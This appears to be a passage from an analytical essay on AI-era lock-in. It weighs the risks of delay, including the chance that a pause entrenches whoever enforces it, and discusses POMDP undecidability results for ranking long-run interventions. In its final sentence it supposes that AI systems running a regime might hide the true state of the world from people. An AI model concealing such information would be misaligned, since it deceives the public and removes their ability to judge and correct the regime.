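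Some choices can't wait. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists opportunities that close early, precedents that are hard to undo and institutions that take years to build. The option-value argument for waiting depends on every choice staying open, so it doesn't apply to bargains that rivals will make only while nobody knows who will win.

Delay can also entrench somebody's power. A cap on computing power needs inspectors who can shut down data centres in other countries, and whoever directs the inspectors may not give up that authority. Forethought's world-government example raises the same worry. A pause might also protect the companies and states that were ahead when it began. A ban on space claims would not stop the strongest of them from growing on Earth and taking most of space when the ban ended.

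We can treat this as another hazard. Suppose there is no risk of extinction, but in each waiting period somebody may seize permanent control and impose a regime worth 2. Waiting then beats Early only if the chance of a seizure is below about 2.2% per period. If the regime were worth −6, the limit would be about 0.8%. With both a 1% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of a seizure that leads to 2, waiting averages about 5.9 and loses to Early, though it would win with either risk alone. So people who propose a pause need to say who would enforce it and what would make the enforcers stop.

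### Whether anyone can compute the answer

An argument made in 2026 threatens all these comparisons. If it is right, no general method can rank long-run interventions, even with perfect knowledge of the probabilities. In the argument, an intervention is a first move followed by the best possible plan, and the world is a partly observed Markov decision process. This is like the model in the section on long-run averages, except that people see only imperfect signals of the state they are in.

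The mathematics comes from Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*. They studied whether, in a given process of this kind, some plan has a value above a given number. They proved that this problem is undecidable when the horizon is infinite, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every process. The result covers discounted totals, undiscounted totals and long-run averages. Without discounting, even approximating the best value is undecidable. According to *Finite-Memory Strategies in POMDPs with Long-Run Average Objectives* (2019), that is true of long-run averages even in "blind" processes, where the decision-maker observes nothing at all. (POMDP is the usual abbreviation for a partly observed process.)

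Suppose people can either lock in Early's certain 6 or enter a partly observed process of deliberation. Entering is better exactly when some plan for that process has a value above 6. An algorithm that could rank every such pair of options would solve the problem that Madani and colleagues proved undecidable, so no such algorithm exists.

But the theorem rules out a single method that works for all processes, and we may still be able to solve the particular one we face. The theorem also concerns finding the best of all possible plans. People can still compare two plans written out in full, each with finitely many instructions and a limited memory, because each plan turns a finite process into an ordinary chain of states whose long-run average they can calculate. The argument applies to any open-ended decision by people who can't see everything that matters, not just to decisions about the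 distant future.

With discounting and bounded welfare, we can in principle calculate the best achievable value as accurately as we like. Suppose welfare is always between 0 and 12 and the discount is 1% per period. Everything after period 706 then adds less to the total value than an extra 0.01 of welfare in every period would. If people have finitely many actions and signals, there are only finitely many plans for the first 706 periods. A computer could in principle check them all, but this is impractical because even two possible actions and no signals allow about 10²¹² plans. Better methods may help in particular cases.

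Under discounting, therefore, only the exact comparison remains undecidable. If two options differ in value at all, a sufficiently accurate calculation will show which is better. The calculation would run for ever only if they were exactly equal, and then it wouldn't matter which one people chose.

Anyone who rejects pure time preference needs a different reply. One is that the world will settle after a short unstable period, so the problem is finite. This is right if everything is certain to be settled by a known date. The defender of the 2026 argument answers that no such date exists, because deliberation ends only when people reach a lasting outcome, and that depends on what they do. Expecting them to reach one in ten periods doesn't guarantee that they will, as the example of endless waiting shows.

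The reply still works under the weaker assumption that nobody can hold the future open indefinitely. Suppose that in every period, whatever people do, there is at least a 1% chance that events settle the future for good, and that we know the long-run value of each settled outcome. Then the chance that anything is still open after 706 periods is below one in a thousand. If welfare is again between 0 and 12, ignoring what happens after that changes the long-run average by less than 0.01.

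Analysts who cut the calculation off much sooner have to guess the value of societies that are still unsettled at the cut-off. They may guess too low, because the prospects of such societies are harder to assess than those of a stable but mediocre regime. That would bias the comparison towards locking in early.

Computer scientists have also found kinds of process for which approximation is possible without discounting. Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues (2024), in *Ergodic Unobservable MDPs*, identify one such kind among processes that people can't observe at all, although the exact problem is still undecidable. Roughly, the effects of the starting point fade in these processes. That excludes a choice between two permanent regimes, where the starting point determines the whole outcome.

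"Revealing" processes, in which people learn the true state from time to time, are more promising. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs with Long-Run Average* (2026) proves that an algorithm can always approximate the long-run average for them, although its running time may grow exponentially with the size of the model. A real lock-in fits this description only if people would sometimes find out for certain what kind of regime they were living under. They might not if the regime, or the AI systems running it, had a reason to hide this.
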